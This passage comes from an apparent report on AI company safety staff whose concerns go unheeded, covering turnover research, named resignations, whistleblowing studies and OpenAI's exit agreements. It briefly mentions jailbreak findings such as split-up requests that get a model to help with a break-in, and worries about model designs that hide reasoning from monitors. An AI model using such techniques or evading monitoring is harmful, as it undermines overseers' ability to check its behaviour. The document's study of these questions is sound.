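The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which printed the email in its report later that year, asked Rocha why he hadn't sent it. He said he did not want to jump the chain of command and that, having already raised the need for pictures, he would defer to the managers' judgment. His answer mixes the reasons that researchers try to separate, since going over his superiors' heads might have hurt him and his request had already been refused once. A colleague learned from the email how worried he was, but the managers had only his milder request. It is impossible to know whether the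 stronger version would have changed their minds.

One unsent email doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that the requests people file don't always reflect how worried they are. A manager at an AI company who rejects a tester's finding and hears nothing more about it could easily conclude that the tester has changed her mind.

### People who go on reporting

Rocha deferred after one refusal, but Harris and Shane Jones at Microsoft kept reporting. Some whistleblowers raise the same problem inside the company repeatedly before reporting it outside. The model can partly explain this, because someone who thinks a flaw endangers many people has a very high B and will keep reporting even when p is tiny. The federal employees' answers fit this explanation, because saving lives mattered most to them.

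People also get something out of reporting that doesn't depend on the result. They may feel they have done their duty, or want a record in case something goes wrong. If this benefit is worth 1 point per report to the red-teamer, she keeps reporting minor findings after two ignored reports and stops only after four. It may be worth much more than 1 to safety staff, since the company hired them to find and report problems. A tester who files nothing will soon have to explain why, while most of the employees in the surveys could keep an idea to themselves without ever being asked about it.

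No published survey appears to have asked AI safety staff whether they stop reporting after being ignored. The main reason to expect them to keep reporting longer than the people in these studies is that formal reports are part of their job, so they will probably keep filing them whether or not anyone acts on them. Informal reports are more likely to stop, such as a message to a lead about something odd in a transcript, or an extra paragraph saying that the standard tests didn't measure what mattered. Nobody requires these, and a tester who has heard nothing back for months has little reason to keep writing them.

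## Do safety staff leave because they were not listened to?

A tester who has stopped writing the extra paragraph may also be looking for another job. Albert Hirschman treated complaining as something people do before leaving or instead of it, which suggests that employees who can speak up are more likely to stay. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, found that this depends on their managers. They studied 136 restaurants over two periods, measuring whether the management team was open to change, whether managers took part in decisions, and whether they could get resources from the wider organisation. Restaurants whose staff spoke up more had higher turnover if managers scored low on these measures, and lower turnover if they scored high.

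Two of those three characteristics concern a manager's power rather than attitude. If the restaurant result also holds at AI companies, testers who report a problem to a friendly but powerless team lead are more likely to leave than testers whose lead can get an engineer assigned to it.

The study compared restaurants rather than individual workers, so it can't show that the people who spoke up were the ones who left. Bad conditions could also have caused both the complaints and the resignations. Even then, being heard could still matter, because a manager with the power to fix bad conditions can remove a reason to leave.

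*Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) surveyed 499 restaurant managers and found that those who intended to leave spoke up less. Intending to leave also helped explain why managers with abusive bosses kept quiet. Emotional attachment to the company did not predict how much managers spoke up. The survey measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many managers left.

One of the two studies links leaving to more speaking up and the other links it to less. They could both be right if people complain, get nowhere, lose interest in the company and go quiet some time before they resign, but neither study followed individuals through all of those stages. *Pre-Quitting Behaviors*, by Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom, adds some support because it found that changes in behaviour that other people can observe predict who will later quit, over and above the usual predictors. A red-teamer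 who stops arguing, to her manager's relief, may be a few months from resigning.

A formal way to complain may also help keep staff. *Voice Effects of Public Sector Unions on Turnover* found that teachers in New York State were less likely to leave school districts with stronger grievance procedures. This may be because such procedures usually require the employer to answer complaints, but districts that agree to them may also be better employers in other ways.

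### What departing staff have said

Since 2024, a number of people have left OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly explained why. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several did so within one week in February 2026. The table covers eight of the best-known departures. Cunningham, Coxon and Zarkesh did not work in safety, but people often cite their resignations as evidence about it.

| Person and departure | Role and service | Main reason given | Specific unheeded report named? |
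|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led the superalignment team; over three years | Disagreement about priorities | No, but he said his team struggled for computing power |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI; six years | Limits on publishing, and a wish for independence | No |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | Safety researcher; four years | The race between AI companies | No |
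| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI, September 2025 | Economics researcher | Pressure on what his team published | No, but he said the company discouraged critical research |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher who worked on pricing and early safety policies; two years | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Led the Safeguards Research Team; joined in 2023 | Pressure to set values aside | No |
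| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, about August 2026 | Led a research infrastructure team; nearly two years | Doubt that Anthropic makes the world better off | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Researcher on model training; four months, after about three years at OpenAI | The race between AI companies | No |

None of the eight publicly described reporting a specific flaw that managers then failed to act on. This doesn't prove there were none, because specific flaws are usually confidential and OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism by former staff until 2024. Someone writing for the public may also prefer to give a broad reason rather than a technical one. Still, their public statements are much better evidence of disagreement with a company's direction than of ignored reports.

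#### Resources

Leike comes closest to saying that his employer did not support his work. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team's experiments needed a lot of computing power, and in July 2023 OpenAI had promised the work 20% of what it had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune*'s Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got it.

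Denying researchers resources can do more damage than ignoring a finding, because they never get to make the finding. But it can also be an ordinary budget decision, since every team at an AI company wants more computing power. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. Later that month Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

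John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same move from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024. He too wanted to focus on alignment, but he said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. Schulman may have been polite about a company he helped found, or the two men may have experienced the same leadership differently. The reason for such moves is therefore less clear than Leike's statement alone would suggest.

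#### Publishing

Brundage wrote that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him, though he did not call them unreasonable. He thought a company was entitled to some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but he wanted to be more independent and to work on questions that affect the whole industry. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to leave.

Before Cunningham left OpenAI, he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, because it was putting AI into the world, was also responsible for building solutions.

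A company can act on a researcher's findings and still stop her from publishing them. A researcher who joined mainly to make a product safer might accept that, but one who sees her job as informing the public would have a reason to leave even if her managers acted on everything she told them.

#### Company decisions and values

Hitzig resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she argued that an advertising business would give the company an incentive to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs. She had joined to help OpenAI anticipate such problems, but had come to think it no longer asked the questions she wanted to answer. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig could have accepted those assurances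 and still resigned, because she objected mainly to where the incentives would lead later.

Sharma's letter is harder to interpret. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", without giving an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reads this as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. But in the passage it quotes, Sharma also applies the remark to himself and to society in general. He hoped to study poetry next. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

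#### The whole industry

Adler wrote that he was terrified by the pace of AI development, that no company had a solution to alignment, and that the race between companies was a very risky gamble. Coxon similarly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that reached more than 100 million people. But he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

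ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment on Coxon's resignation, and noted that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger agreed with much of what Coxon said but did not resign, so alarm about the industry is not enough to explain why one person leaves and another stays.

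Zarkesh gave the most detailed account of coming to doubt a safety-minded company in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He describes Anthropic's staff and leaders as sincere, but argues that people who trust their own company more than its rivals can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for decisions that might make Anthropic fall behind. He also credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work.

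Adler and Coxon objected to the race itself, so a prompt answer to every report would not have satisfied them. Zarkesh's complaint is closer to that of a red-teamer whose reports are ignored. If managers demand overwhelming evidence before they delay a release, they will reject one well-argued report after another, and the red-teamer may conclude that the company's strategy is the problem.

#### Losing the argument

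In an older case, an employee left after colleagues had heard and answered his concerns. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior role at Anthropic, resigned in April 2023 after about eight months, according to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*. He thought the company put too much work into commercial products and doubted that its safety approach would hold up for more capable models. He found his colleagues very persuasive and could not win any arguments with them, but he still felt the work was not what mattered. He recalls leaders who could be receptive to criticism.

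Vendrov reconstructed this from memory and warns against taking it to describe Anthropic as a whole. Still, he left even though he was given good reasons. A tester who is given reasons for a refusal may learn for the first time that she and her managers disagree about something basic, whereas with no answer she could keep hoping they agreed with her and were just busy.

#### Dismissals

Some safety staff leave because the company makes them. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026. They had raised concerns about new model designs that would write out less of their reasoning, leaving people less to monitor. Balesni had proposed that companies agree to avoid such designs, and says he discussed the idea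 with a board member and a senior executive.

OpenAI says it fired the three employees for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree with them that models should remain possible to monitor. If so, the company may have dismissed them even though it accepted their argument.

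As with Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal, nobody can tell whether they would have stayed. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* treats dismissal as a separate outcome of speaking up because managers control it. Counting everyone who left would combine dismissals with resignations. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is in dispute with OpenAI, so his account needs confirmation, but it describes how a dismissal might affect staff who never consider quitting.

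### How many leave

The most widely quoted figure for departures from a safety team comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. That August, he told Sharon Goldman, for *Fortune*'s *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company still had about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He thought people had been "individually giving up", and did not describe a coordinated walkout.

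If he was right, 47% of the group had left, most of them within several months. Figures for whole companies are much lower. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports research by the investment firm SignalFire on people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The last column of the table converts the two-year figures into an equivalent constant yearly loss.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
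|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These rates are not unusual. In the United States, around 2% of employees quit each month in 2024, or roughly a quarter over the year, though that average includes restaurants and shops, where people quit more often. The reported effect of the workshop at the consumer-goods multinational that Ashraf and colleagues studied implies that about 0.8% of the office staff who were not invited left each month, or 9% a year.

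At OpenAI's overall rate of 18%, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. A loss of 14 would be very unlikely by chance if each person decided independently, but they probably did not. Several may have been reacting to the same events. OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, and the company broke up the superalignment team when its leaders left in May 2024. Close colleagues also tend to follow one another to a new employer. Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's estimate, and the result depends on whom he counted as working on safety. The figures are reasonable evidence that OpenAI lost safety staff unusually fast in 2024, but weak evidence about the cause.

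By contrast, Anthropic's most recent figure for "regrettable attrition" was 1%, for the twelve months to September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), which credits the number to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Companies generally use the term for the loss of people they wanted to keep, so the figure leaves out anyone managers were happy to lose, which might include testers who often argued with them.

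A company-wide departure rate can also hide losses in one team. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cites an estimate of more than 2,500 employees. If 1% of 2,500 employees left, that would be 25 people. If five of them came from a single safety team of 20, that team would have lost a quarter of its members, and the company could still correctly report a 1% departure rate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a retention rate for its safety staff.

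### Other reasons to go or stay

According to Rubenstein (2017), much research on turnover starts from a 1958 theory by James March and Herbert Simon, in which quitting depends on how much a person wants to leave and how easily they can. Having a report ignored mainly affects how much a person wants to leave. Leaving is easier for AI researchers than for most workers because several very rich companies are competing to hire them.

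IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* reports that some leading researchers have received pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars. The headline refers to a remark Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly made in private about people who had left. He is said to worry that newer staff care more about money than about the company's mission. Someone who leaves for a rival may give safety as the reason because it sounds better than money, but a rival's offer can also make it possible for a researcher whose concerns were ignored to finally leave.

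Where staff go next gives some indication of why they left. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety, which would attract people who felt ignored at OpenAI. It was also, in SignalFire's words, "the hot new startup", which would attract people who had never filed a safety report. A wish to continue his research explains Leike's move better than a wish for money, but he could have wanted both.

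People who leave without another job lined up seem a clearer case. Maertz and Campion, in *Profiles in Quitting*, classified 159 leavers by how they had decided to quit, and found the most negative feelings among those who had no other job. They suggest that such people quit on impulse. That may not hold for AI researchers, who often have enough savings to live on for a year and so can decide carefully to quit without another job.

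Reorganisations can push people out without anyone rejecting their findings. When OpenAI broke up the superalignment team, and Brundage's AGI Readiness team a few months later, the remaining members had to accept new managers and possibly new work. A researcher who leaves at that point may be reacting to the loss of her team. She may also see the closure as the company's response to the team's reports. In that case, it is hard to separate the reorganisation from the ignored reports as causes of her departure.

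People often stay in a job because of their shares, which companies usually grant on condition that the employee stays for a set time. After that, the shares vest, meaning the employee can keep them. Coxon said Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any vested, and he left two months short of that. Vendrov also left before his shares vested, and says he hadn't thought about them. Giving up shares makes a stated reason for leaving more believable, though Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he later promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations.

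Anthropic's 1% covers the year just before its shares began trading in November 2026, when staff had an unusually strong financial reason to stay. Many will still have to wait to cash in because of vesting conditions and restrictions on selling. If dissatisfied staff have been waiting for the money, departures should rise as these limits end. A rise would not prove that managers had ignored staff, since contented people with several million dollars also retire or start companies.

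How a company chooses its staff may also keep attrition low. The Free Press Journal cites a report that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Staff who joined for the mission may tolerate more disappointment than other employees, as long as they believe the company really would give up its ambitions for safety.

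### Who remains

Even a moderate difference in departure rates can change a team's makeup within two years. Suppose 8 of the 20 people on a safety team are highly concerned about the company's models, and 30% of them leave each year because managers don't act on their reports. The other 12 leave at 10% a year, and the company hires no replacements. After two years, about 4 of the remaining 14 people would be highly concerned, a drop from 40% of the team to about 29%.

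| | Highly concerned | Others | Total | Share highly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| After one year | 5.6 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 34% |
| After two years | 3.9 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 29% |

(The fractions are averages over many such teams.)

Turnover would give managers little warning. The team loses 18% of its members in the first year and 17% of the rest in the second, because some of the people most likely to leave have already gone. After two years 68% remain, close to the 67% that SignalFire found for OpenAI as a whole. So a team can lose half of its most concerned members while its retention looks normal for the industry.

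The change could also look as if people had become less candid. If each highly concerned member files six reports a year and each of the others files two, the average falls from 3.6 reports per person to about 3.1, even though nobody has changed how often they report. In a staff survey, the team would seem less worried than two years earlier, and a manager might credit better safeguards.

Hiring slows the decline in the share of highly concerned staff but doesn't stop it. If the company fills every vacancy at the end of each year and 40% of recruits are highly concerned, the share still falls to about 31% after two years, because the concerned recruits also leave faster. It falls to about 25% if only 20% of recruits are highly concerned, which could happen if applicants have read the resignation letters.

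The rates are invented, and the real difference could be smaller or reversed. People who think the danger is greatest have the strongest reasons both to leave a company that ignores them and to stay and keep trying. A smaller share of highly concerned staff isn't necessarily bad if those who left had been raising too many false alarms. To find out, a company would have to record how concerned staff were and how their reports turned out before anyone resigned, then compare those who left with those who stayed.

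### The argument for staying

A concerned researcher on the hypothetical team might also have reasons to stay. If she leaves, the company may replace her with someone less worried, and her colleagues lose an ally in future arguments. She loses access to unreleased models and to the people who make decisions about them, and she can't publish most of what she knows.

The dismissed OpenAI researchers had used their access as employees. Korbak argued inside the company that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, needed enough access to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR. Coxon later called the resulting report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned within days of it. The report might have appeared without Korbak. He could hardly have had that role from outside the company, but staying also exposed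 him to dismissal.

Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, wants more staff to object loudly from inside AI companies, and sometimes to quit and speak out. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that this pressure has worked well given the modest effort behind it. Many people at these companies want to do the right thing, he says, and the companies fear that staff will see them as the "bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. Hirschman made a related point, that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. If every dissatisfied researcher stayed regardless, managers would have less to fear from ignoring them.

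Resigning can occasionally achieve more than years of internal argument. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress, and Altman agreed with him. But staff at several companies had already signed a letter asking for a slowdown, and the Hugging Face report had alarmed many people, so it is unclear how much Coxon's resignation contributed. It also reached a far larger audience than most resignations do.

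The main weakness of the argument for staying is its convenience. It lets a researcher keep her salary, her unvested shares and her good opinion of herself, and it can always be made again because there is always another release to influence. Zarkesh writes that he did not fully see his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic. But someone who has just given up a well-paid job also has a motive to believe that leaving was right. A researcher who wants to guard against this could write down, before her next report, what would persuade her that staying no longer helps, such as three serious findings in a year with no reply, and then keep track of whether it happens.

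## When do ignored staff take a concern outside the company?

A safety researcher whose managers keep ignoring her reports can also tell someone outside the company, before or after she resigns. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), a reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that whistleblowers usually go to the press only as a last resort. By then, most have raised the problem informally, often more than once, and almost all have tried an official channel without success.

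### From the line manager to the regulator

A reporter meets only the people who go to the press, but *Whistleblowing* (2013), by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, covers a wider group. Public Concern at Work, a British charity, ran a confidential advice line for people who had seen wrongdoing at work. The researchers coded its notes on 1,000 callers from August 2009 to December 2010, many of them in health, care and education. Of the 1,000 callers, 868 had already raised their concern at least once.

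Just over half of the 868 people went to their line manager first. On a second attempt, people most often went to a more senior manager. On a third, the most common routes were a formal grievance (25%) and a regulator (21%).

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who got this far | 868 | 483 | 141 |
| Went outside the organisation | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| Said nothing was done | 74% | 63% | 44% |
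| Said there was an investigation | 20% | 31% | 52% |
| Lost their job | 8% | 11% | 13% |

The rows on what was done cover only callers whose notes mention it, 637 after the first attempt and 71 after the third. The last row gives dismissals as a share of everyone who made the attempt. Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich give much higher dismissal rates, from 24% after the first attempt to about a third after the third, because they count only callers who mentioned a response from management, good or bad, and most callers did not.

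Only ten of the 1,514 reports in the study went to the media. Regulators received 118, and bodies such as the police and members of parliament received 97.

The share of callers who said nothing was done was lower among those who had tried more often, falling from 74% to 44%, so trying again seems to help. But people who try three times probably have better evidence or a worse problem than people who try once. The study also overstates how often employers ignore a first report, because people whose managers dealt with the matter at once had little reason to call an advice line. Some callers who had tried only once will have tried again after the call. The outcome is known in only 39 cases, and the wrongdoing had stopped in 21 of them.

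In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips use data from the same advice line to study whistleblowing as a series of attempts to raise a concern. They build on an earlier suggestion that people can become whistleblowers without meaning to, because of how their managers respond. A red-teamer who sends an unanswered report to a board member may think she is still doing her job, while her managers think she has bypassed them. Leopold Aschenbrenner described something like this at OpenAI.

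### Who goes outside

*From Inaction to External Whistleblowing* (Kaptein, 2009) surveyed 5,065 people at American organisations with at least 200 employees. They rated eight aspects of their organisation's ethical culture and said how they would respond if they saw wrongdoing there.

People were less inclined to take a concern outside their organisation, or to look the other way, if they thought that the organisation punished wrongdoing and learned from it, and that they could discuss problems openly. So if a company never acts on reports, its inaction may lead most of its testers to go quiet and one to call a regulator, which could badly surprise managers who had noticed only that fewer people were raising concerns.

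In more transparent organisations, where wrongdoing was easier to see, people were more inclined to do nothing or to go outside, and less inclined to tell a manager. Kaptein suggests that there seems little point in telling managers what they already know. A tester is in that position once her managers have read her report and refused to act on it. They would learn nothing new from another report, but a regulator may not know about the flaw.

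Culture explained only about 6% of the differences in people's willingness to report a concern outside the company, compared with 23% for reporting to a manager. Written rules may matter even less. *Predictors of external whistleblowing* found that informal policies and a supervisor's support were related to the decision to report externally, but formal policies did not significantly predict it.

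### What people say and what they do

Kaptein asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to intending to blow the whistle than to doing it. This is probably because an imagined case leaves out much of what affects a real decision, such as how good the evidence is, whether a colleague will back the employee up and whether the employee can afford to lose the job. Without those details, people have to answer from their general attitudes.

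*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) compared intentions to report wrongdoing with actual reporting in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company and said whether they had reported it. The others said how likely they would be to report an imagined case. In both groups, fear of retaliation was associated with less reporting, and compliance measures such as staff training were associated with more. Both associations were stronger in the real cases. The coefficient for fear was −0.32 in real cases and −0.08 in imagined ones. Oelrich concludes that the same factors matter in both situations, but that people underestimate how much.

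For those two factors, this is roughly the opposite of what Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found. Oelrich's scoring may explain some of the difference. People who had faced a real case could answer only yes or no, which he scored as 5 and 1, while everyone else could also choose points in between. Answers further apart tend to produce larger coefficients. When he kept only the "very likely" and "very unlikely" answers to the imagined case and used a method suited to yes-or-no outcomes, the gap for fear almost disappeared (−0.40 for real cases, −0.35 for imagined ones).

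His measure of fear also includes the worry that nobody would investigate the case properly, which is closer to a sense of futility than to fear. He also asked about reporting in general, so his results don't show who takes a concern outside the company. A company that asks its testers whether they would contact a regulator should put little weight on the answers.

### Who suffers for it

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that a whistleblower's circumstances may be the best guide to whether the employer will retaliate. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* links a lack of support from others to retaliation against both men and women. Men with little power also suffered more retaliation, as did women who reported wrongdoing that was serious or affected them directly. Women who suffered retaliation were more likely to blow the whistle again through an external channel,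 but men were not. So a manager who punishes an internal report to keep a problem quiet may make an external report more likely.

Among the British callers, employers tended to ignore junior staff and dismiss senior ones. Going to a regulator seemed to offer some protection from dismissal. Of callers who took their second attempt to a regulator and mentioned a response from management, 16% lost their jobs, compared with 29% for second attempts of all kinds. But more than half of this regulator group faced another formal reprisal, such as suspension or demotion. *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework* (Vandekerckhove and James, 2013) uses the same cases to suggest that whistleblowing plausibly succeeds more often when the concern goes to a regulator. The groups are small, and people with strong evidence may be more willing to approach a regulator.

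### An airport red team

The best-known case of a red team whose work went unused comes from airport security. Before September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw security at American airports, and its red team tested checkpoints by trying to get weapons and imitation explosives past them. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team usually succeeded. He said officials responded by telling the team not to write up some of its results and not to retest some of the weakest airports.

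He says he warned senior officials and government watchdogs before the attacks of 11 September 2001, without result. After the attacks he made a formal disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that receives reports of wrongdoing from government employees. The office referred the matter to the Department of Transportation, and in March 2003 it announced that the department's investigation had confirmed the core of his disclosure, that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and thereby created a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

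That finding concerns how the agency ran the team. It doesn't mean that acting on the team's reports would have stopped the hijackers, who appear to have relied mainly on small knives. The rules at the time allowed passengers to carry blades shorter than four inches.

Dzakovic's account also describes a loss of candour that research on discouraged employees would miss. If officials told testers not to write up their results, the reports would have stopped however willing the testers were to file them. He stayed in government service, but later said the agency that took over airport security had given him entry-level work. By his account, a formal finding in his favour did not get him his old role back.

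### Disclosures from AI companies

The most relevant collection of AI cases is *Case Studies* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports and campaigns for whistleblowers in the industry. *Case Studies* relies on public information and describes six cases with named whistleblowers and sixteen with anonymous ones. AIWI asked the named whistleblowers for comments but did not contact the companies.

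AIWI's labels record an internal report in four of its 22 cases, although AIWI says that most insiders first raise their concerns internally. The four are Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla and Shane Jones at Microsoft. Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. AIWI labels the other two named cases and all sixteen anonymous ones as external only.

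The true number is probably higher, because anonymous sources have good reason not to tell a journalist which managers they spoke to first when that could identify them. According to AIWI, in at least one of the sixteen cases, safety staff at xAI had raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company had not acted on them.

All sixteen anonymous cases reached the public through journalists, whereas the British callers hardly ever went to the press. AIWI can include only cases that have become public, and confidential reports to regulators usually don't, so this difference doesn't mean that AI staff prefer reporters to regulators. Still, a tester who thinks a model is unsafe may not know of any official body that would deal with it, while a nurse knows which regulator oversees her hospital.

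AIWI says every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect. Krupski won two legal cases against Tesla and about £10,000 in compensation, and AIWI reports that he remains unemployed. Jones still works at Microsoft.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity.

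Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later estimated how many safety staff had left OpenAI, refused to sign. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it, which he had not known about. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, with his signature on them, though executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless that promise was mutual. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five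 were publicly confirmed as released. Others may have been released but seen no reason to announce it.

According to Transformer, a second dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures.

The exit agreements make older departures hard to interpret. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2022 and never criticised it may have been content or may have been protecting her shares. The agreements may also have affected people who still worked there and knew about them, because an employee who could not afford to lose her equity would not be free to speak even after resigning.

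### Two open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all current or former OpenAI staff, signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

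The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

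The last commitment would have made the usual sequence a rule. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. They claimed the right to go public only if there was no such process yet or if it failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline. AIWI thinks the letter and Kokotajlo's case influenced later legislation, but concedes that the direct link is unknown.

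In July 2026, employees at several AI companies called for a slowdown in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The earlier letter had instead asked for safer ways to report problems.

Signing an open letter is safer than leaking a document because signatories don't have to reveal anything confidential, and a large group would be harder to punish than one person. But neither letter could get a particular flaw fixed. If the red-teamer's report on split-up requests is still in the queue, signing a letter about the pace of the industry won't get it acted on. A letter can show her that staff at other companies share her worries, though, which may make her next report feel less risky.

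### The case for confidentiality

Transformer acknowledges that executives worry broad rights to disclose would make their companies unmanageable and let staff give away trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A better argument against disclosing safety reports is that it can harm people outside the company. The red-teamer's transcripts are working instructions for getting the model to help with a break-in, so publishing them before a fix would help attackers more than anyone else. Misuse reviewers handle private conversations, and leaking one as evidence could harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

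Leaks can also make staff less candid. A researcher who expects to see her memo in a newspaper may write a blander one, or raise her concern in a conversation that leaves no record. A company's hunt for leakers can have the same effect. AIWI includes a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and used it to work out who could have leaked information to the press. A tester who knows about such a tool might hesitate to put a serious concern in writing, even to her own lead, because the message would make her a suspect if the concern later reached the press.

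The red-teamer could tell a regulator that the company released a model with a known severe weakness without revealing how the weakness works. The argument for secrecy also doesn't support a ban on criticism like OpenAI's, which covered opinions based entirely on public information.

The argument for keeping a flaw secret also weakens the longer the flaw goes unfixed, because someone else may publish it, as happened with the login flaw Andrew Harris found at Microsoft. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This works less well for AI models, because a company may not know how to remove a weakness within 90 days, and some instructions would be dangerous to publish at any time.

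Without the red-teamer's transcripts, an outsider can't easily tell a serious warning from a grudge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, as ways to learn more than companies choose to disclose. An evaluator with access to the model could repeat the red-teamer's test and confirm the flaw without publishing the method.

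## What do company policies and the law promise someone who reports?

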